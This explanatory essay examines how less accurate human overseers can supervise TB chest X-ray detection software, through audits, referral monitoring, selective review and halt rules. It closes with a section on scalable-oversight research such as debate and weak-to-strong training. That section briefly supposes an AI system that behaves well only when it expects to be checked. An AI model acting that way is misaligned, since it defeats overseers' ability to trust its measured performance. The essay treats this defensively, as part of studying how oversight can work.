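Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Few people had tested this assumption, and the evidence suggested to him that people mostly can't. He argues that the promise of human oversight also does harm, because it makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it.

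The first half of the argument applies well to X-rays. The professional radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues were no more accurate on average when they could see an AI's predictions, and a clinical officer would probably struggle more. The second half depends on the product. One of the programs that Codlin and colleagues tested did no better than chance, and a buyer might have accepted it because a doctor would check its results. WHO would prevent this within its own scheme by excluding assistive software.

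Requiring a less accurate reader to approve a good CAD product's results would make the system worse. Independent studies have measured the software's accuracy, so it doesn't need a human check to make it acceptable. This problem is different from the one that most concerns Green.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public should then be able to review and approve the plan. This test is more demanding than anything in Articles 14 and 26. Our clinic could give good evidence for the software but none for the officer's veto. The test is also more practical in TB screening than in many of the areas Green has in mind, because a programme can check whether a rejected flag was TB by testing the person's sputum. When a judge overrules an algorithm and jails someone, nobody can observe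 what that person would have done if released.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

The case for human involvement also rests on accountability. If the software sends home a woman with TB, somebody should have to explain why, help her and prevent it from happening again. The Tondo team could do much of this. It could explain that it raised the threshold to 32 knowing that this would save about 400 tests and miss about seven known cases. An officer who glanced at the woman's X-ray and agreed with the software could say only that the X-ray looked normal. Accountability is therefore a reason to name the person responsible for the threshold, even though that person may never see an X-ray.

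Consent also requires a person, though not an expert X-ray reader, to tell patients what the X-ray is for and what a high score will lead to, and to let them refuse. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when high-risk systems help make decisions about them, but only for a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit, and not for AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device. Health laws may still require clinics to tell patients.

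Patients should also be able to contest a result, which doesn't require giving the officer a veto. A man who has coughed for a month but gets a low score needs someone who can order a test anyway, and a man who gets a high score can decline the test.

A harder objection is that people are owed a human judgement about their case, even if it is less accurate. Many people feel this way about prison sentences, and some may feel the same about their chest X-rays. But a referral for a sputum test is a small imposition, and a negative result usually means that nothing more is required of the patient. Being told that nothing is wrong is more serious, because it may end the search for the disease. If anyone is owed a human judgement, it is therefore the people whom the software clears, but a reader who checks only flagged images does not see their X-rays.

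Liability is the weakest reason for requiring the officer's signature. A signature gives an injured patient someone to blame, but that person may have had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the nearest human takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. An officer who fears this might approve every software result, or refer almost everyone. The law could instead hold the manufacturer responsible for defects, and the programme for its threshold and staffing.

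## How can a less accurate person still supervise the software?

A clinical officer who reads X-rays less accurately than CAD can still supervise it if the job relies on something other than rereading the X-rays. The table shows six ways to do this, of which only selective review requires the officer to judge images.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What they must know |
|---|---|---|
| Add-only referral | Orders tests for people the software cleared, but can't cancel a test | The patient's symptoms and history |
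| Laboratory as referee | Collects sputum whenever staff and software disagree | How to get a good sample |
| Audit of cleared people | Tests a random sample of people below the threshold | How to draw the sample and read small numbers |
| Programme monitoring | Tracks referrals and test results each week | What is normal for the site |
| Selective review | Reads only the images that a rule sends them | How to read those images |
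| Authority to halt | Stops using the software after a fault | What a fault looks like and what to do instead |

### Adding tests and letting the laboratory decide

When staff can add tests but not cancel them, their mistakes waste money and laboratory time. The 720 tests prompted by the Vietnamese physicians' own suspicions found 10 cases, at about $720 per case if each test costs $10, as assumed earlier. A programme could cap the cost by limiting how many extra tests each clinic can add per day.

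The bigger danger is that the rule isn't enforced, as in the Vietnamese programme that Innes and colleagues describe, where physicians could ignore the software's flags. It would be safer for the person who takes the X-ray to give a sputum cup to everyone who scores above the threshold, without waiting for a doctor's order.

Staff can still record that they disagree with a flag. If the patient gets a test anyway, the result shows, at no extra cost, whether a veto would have missed a case of TB. In the earlier worked example, 7% of the patients whose flags the reader rejected had TB, so testing 200 of them would find about 14 cases. That is much better evidence about a veto than the Vietnamese programme could collect.

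Laboratory tests can miss cases, though, so a negative result doesn't prove that the software was wrong. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Chest X-ray Computer-Aided Detection Software*, one routine sputum sample found only 7 of the 23 cases among the South African household contacts.

Taking a second sample from the people with the highest scores is an inexpensive way to find cases that the first test missed. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (2026) describes a mobile screening programme in Nigeria where Xpert detected 174 cases of TB of the lungs. Staff then followed up people who had tested negative on Xpert but scored at least 80 on CAD4TB, and found 11 more cases.

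### Testing people whom the software cleared

None of this reveals TB in people whom both the software and the staff think are healthy. To find it, a programme has to test some of them. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have TB, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It clears 6,940 people, 10 of whom have TB, or about 1 in 700. If a share *p* of the cleared people have TB, the number of tests *n* that gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case is

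*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

| Share of all people with TB | Cleared people per missed case | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,394 | about 4,200 |
| 1% | 694 | about 2,100 |
| 2% | 344 | about 1,030 |
| 15% | 41 | about 120 |

A triage clinic where 15% of patients have TB could do this in a few weeks. In community screening, 2,100 tests would cost about $21,000 and find three cases on average. Finding three would only narrow the software's true sensitivity to between about 76% and 98%. If the programme found none, it could be fairly confident that the software was catching at least 90% of cases.

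Detecting a decline takes even more tests. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the software would miss twice as many cases. To have about an 80% chance of noticing this, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, the programme would need to test around 6,200 people the software had cleared. That is about twice the 3,060 tests it would run on everyone the software flags among 10,000 people.

Where TB is rarer, such an audit is impractical. In *Accuracy of an automated system for tuberculosis detection on chest radiographs*, Melendez, Hogeweg and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of CAD4TB on 38,961 X-rays from homeless people, prisoners and drug users in London. At a threshold that caught 83 of the 87 people with TB, the software cleared 21,660 people, including the other four. An audit would have to test about 16,000 of the cleared people to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of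 those four. The study reports that 99.98% of cleared people were free of TB, but this mostly reflects how rare TB was, since 99.78% of everyone screened was free of it.

All these figures hold only if the test finds every case. If it found only 7 in 23 cases, as in the South African households, the number of tests would rise from 2,100 to about 6,800.

Testing people whose X-rays score just below the threshold is much more productive. Sung and colleagues' results from Uganda show what an audit below the recommended threshold of 0.5 would find.

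| Score | Positive tests | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.49 | 11 of 498 (2.2%) | about 135 |
| 0.3–0.39 | 16 of 747 (2.1%) | about 140 |
| 0.2–0.29 | 11 of 1,176 (0.9%) | about 320 |
| 0.1–0.19 | 17 of 2,166 (0.8%) | about 380 |
| Below 0.1 | Nobody tested (0.1% assumed) | about 3,000 |

With 135 tests in the top band, a manager could start to judge whether a lower threshold is worthwhile. But this band contains only about a tenth of the cases that a threshold of 0.5 would miss. On the study's main assumption, about half of the missed cases scored below 0.1. If 0.3% of the people in that lowest group had TB, the group would contain about three-quarters of the missed cases. A kind of TB that the software can't detect at all would also fall in this group, so sampling near the threshold is a poor way to look for blind spots.

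A programme can combine the two approaches by sampling the bands at different rates and weighting the results, as Chen and colleagues recommend. In Uganda, 1,000 tests spread at random among people scoring below 0.5 would find about two cases. Splitting the tests equally between those above and below 0.1 would find six or seven. However, each case found below 0.1 would represent 88 people, so finding one more or one fewer by chance could greatly change the estimate of missed cases.

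*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* recommends testing everyone's sputum in a pilot phase. Before the programme relies on the software, these tests show which cases it misses, but they can't detect a fault that arises later.

### Watching referrals and results

Programme monitoring costs almost nothing because it uses records the programme already keeps, and it works well for detecting sudden, large changes. When Codlin and colleagues ran a newer version of Lunit's software at the old threshold, the number of tests rose by 36%. At a site that screens 87 people a day and normally refers a third of them, the same rise would increase referrals from 29 to about 40 a day. Over a five-day week, the total would go from about 145 to nearly 200, which is far more than chance would explain, and a clerk could notice the increase without looking at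 any X-rays.

Managers have to watch for falls as well as rises in the number of people the software flags. Fehr and colleagues found that three versions of CAD4TB were about equally accurate overall, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80, but produced very different results at the same threshold. At a threshold of 40, version 6 had a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 33.3%, while version 7 had 66.7% and 84.6%. Among 10,000 people, 100 of them with TB, version 6 would flag about 6,690 people and miss about 11 TB cases, while version 7 would flag about 1,590 and miss about 33.

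| CAD4TB version, threshold of 40 | Tests | Cases found | Cases missed | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 6,690 | 89 | 11 | 1.3% |
| 7 | about 1,590 | 67 | 33 | 4.2% |

After the update, the share of tests that are positive and the number of missed cases both triple. The sharp fall in referrals is the only warning sign.

Small declines in the software's sensitivity don't show up in routine data. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% while the referral rate stayed the same, a site that screens 10,000 people a year, 100 of them with tuberculosis, would find 80 cases instead of 90. The number could easily vary that much from year to year by chance.

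Staff can detect software changes that the weekly figures don't show by running a stored set of X-rays through each new version and comparing the scores. Even a hundred images would probably have revealed the jump in Lunit's scores before any patient was affected. Staff could instead run the old and new versions side by side on current patients' X-rays, but Codlin and colleagues doubt that programmes will do this. Neither check requires staff to interpret an image. A stored set won't show that the patients have changed or that an X-ray machine has deteriorated.

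Innes and colleagues tried a more elaborate indicator in Vietnam. Every quarter, they calculated the threshold that would best meet their targets among the people who had been tested. It rose from 0.615 to 0.677, then fell to 0.654. They interpret such shifts as possible signs of a change in the patients or in physicians' decisions, so a manager can use the indicator to decide when to investigate, but not to determine what to fix.

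For programmes with little money, Chen and colleagues suggest a minimum package of version records, monitoring of referral numbers, occasional random testing and agreed triggers for escalating a problem. They point out that nobody has validated the full set of safeguards they propose.

### Sending only some images to a reader

Jiang and colleagues propose having the software in Yichang read every X-ray and radiologists check only those it flags. Radiologists would read 13,515 images instead of 93,319, a reduction of 85.5%. These figures are calculated from old records, and nobody has tried the scheme on patients.

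If radiologists review only the X-rays that the software flags, they have less work but can still reject a flag. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this arrangement would find between 25.6% and 83.9% of confirmed TB cases, depending on how many of the software's correct flags the radiologists accept. At the low end, the clinics would find no more TB than they did without the software.

The figures suggest a safer version of the scheme. The 4,618 people who scored above 0.75 included 189 of the 273 confirmed cases. If all of them went straight for a test, the scheme would find at least 69% of cases whatever the radiologists did. The radiologists could then look for the remaining 40 flagged cases among the 8,897 people who scored between 0.35 and 0.75. They would read even fewer images, and their mistakes would put far fewer patients at risk.

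*Applicability of artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection (AI–CAD) for pulmonary tuberculosis* (2024) models a scheme in which readers may remove only images that look normal to them. At one threshold, readers would see 21% of the images, sputum tests would fall to 15% of the original number, and the programme would keep 96% of the people with a positive Xpert result. At the other, the figures would be 37%, 17% and 98%. Letting readers remove images in this way can therefore do little harm if the readers are good, but the radiologist in rural South Africa who read 19 of 99 confirmed cases as normal would have done more harm.

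A fixed score range is a crude way to decide which images a reader should see. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes CoDoC, a method that learns from data which images to show the reader. For a set of past patients, CoDoC needs the software's score, the reader's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses these to find the scores at which the reader's decision would be better than the software's.

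When a score is above the threshold, the software flags the X-ray, and giving the decision to the reader changes the result only if the reader rejects the flag. So at each of these scores, CoDoC compares the false alarms the reader would remove with the TB cases the reader would miss, weighted by how much the programme values specificity and sensitivity. Below the threshold, it compares the TB cases the reader would catch with the false alarms the reader would raise. Because few patients have exactly the same score, CoDoC smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores.

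Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on half of the 23,954 patients in the Dhaka data and tested it on the other half. The radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%.

| Product | CAD alone (sensitivity, specificity) | With CoDoC (sensitivity, specificity) | Readings per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9%, 65.6% | 90.5%, 68.3% | about 345 |
| 2 | 89.5%, 62.5% | 89.3%, 64.2% | about 270 |
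| 3 | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% | about 265 |
| 4 | 91.9%, 67.9% | 90.6%, 70.8% | not reported |
| 5 | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% | not reported |

CoDoC significantly improved on the first three products, but the gains were small for the work involved. They amount to about 23, 14 and 42 fewer tests per 1,000 people. If a test costs $10, a radiologist's reading would pay for itself only if it cost less than 50 cents to $1.60, depending on the product.

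For products 4 and 5, the most accurate, specificity rose only as sensitivity fell, and Dvijotham and colleagues found no real benefit. They then favored the method by allowing up to ten separate score ranges and training it on the test patients themselves, but it could still hardly improve on the software. No rule based on the score alone could have picked out images on which these radiologists were usefully better than the two products. A district clinical officer would probably add even less.

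CoDoC may be more useful for testing whether a human check is worth having. A programme could run it on past patients before paying for readers. But the programme would need a laboratory result for each patient, and would have to repeat the test after any software update that changed the scores.

### Stopping the software

Clinic staff can notice some faults. Melendez and colleagues could not process 367 of the London images because the files were corrupted, and anyone can see when a score is missing. Staff can also notice if every patient since lunch has scored above 90.

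A halt is safer than a veto because everyone can see it and someone has to explain it. It can also have a clear trigger. At the site that screens 87 people a day and refers a third, a rule to stop at 40 referrals in a day would take effect by chance only about once in 100 working days.

If the clinical officer then takes over the reading and misses as many cases as the Zhongmu radiologists did, a false alarm could do more harm than the fault. Collecting sputum from everyone who comes that day would be better. For 87 people, this means 58 extra tests, or about $580. If the laboratory can't process that many samples, staff can store the images and score them once the software works again, although some patients will be hard to find by then.

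Staff on site could be allowed to stop the software, with the programme team checking it on the stored images before deciding when to restart it. Chen and colleagues recommend a plan for returning to the previous version. Evidence is lacking on how staff in TB clinics use the power to stop the software.

### Research on overseers weaker than the AI

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the more general problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Their experiments often use a weaker AI model, or a person without the relevant knowledge, as the overseer. The researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how well the overseer does.

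In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from answers supplied by a weaker one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, cite a 2024 study by Burns and colleagues as evidence that such training can bring out the strong model's abilities. The TB equivalent would be training CAD on clinic staff's readings. The software could learn the underlying pattern and surpass the staff if their mistakes were random, but if they all mistook old scars for active disease, it would probably learn to do the same. Developers can avoid this by training on laboratory results instead.

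In another approach, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. On related topics it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. When weaker AI models were the judges, the effect on accuracy ranged from significant gains to losses.

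In everyday use, people more often face a single AI adviser than a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges do worse than they do with a debate. Many of the human judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Elasky and colleagues tested what makes a critic useful. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a second copy of that model criticized or endorsed the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Adding the critic clearly helped the judge in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two, compared with using the proposer alone. Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added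 no measurable benefit.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judges did 6.3% better when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated. Stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with the collaborative format. The best format seems to depend on how weak the overseer is.

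These methods don't transfer easily to a TB clinic because CAD produces a number, with no argument that a clinical officer could question or a second product could rebut. The nearest equivalent to a critic would be to run another CAD product on the images the first one cleared, and test the people the second one flags. This would help only if the two products missed different cases, and it would require a second licence.

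The clinic also has a big advantage, since an Xpert test costing around $10 can settle most disagreements without anyone judging the image. Elasky and colleagues chose problems with answers a computer could check, and say it is unknown whether their findings apply where no such check exists. Supervisors of a system that designs experiments or gives policy advice may have no equivalent test. Without one, add-only referral loses most of its appeal, because it relies on a cheap way to correct the overseer's mistakes.

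CAD has no aims of its own, and it scores an audited image the same way as any other. Its accuracy on a random sample of past patients is therefore a fair guide to its accuracy on future ones, as long as the software and population stay the same. A system that was trying to pass its checks might behave well only when it expected to be checked. Much of the theory of debate is about guarding against dishonest systems, a problem that TB programmes don't have.

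In both fields, the overseer's performance needs to be measured. Elasky and colleagues recommend finding out before deployment whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. A TB programme can use CoDoC to find out whether its readers add anything to the software's readings. In both cases, a weak overseer does better when given a specific claim to check than when simply asked to agree or disagree.

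The arithmetic of rare failures also applies in other settings, and rarer failures take more checks to rule out. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 700 with 95% confidence takes about 2,100 checks without a failure, and ruling out one above 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A TB programme can tolerate some misses while it gathers this evidence, because most people whose disease it finds late can still be treated. Sampling gives much less protection where a single failure would be irreversible, even if the overseer can recognize every failure.
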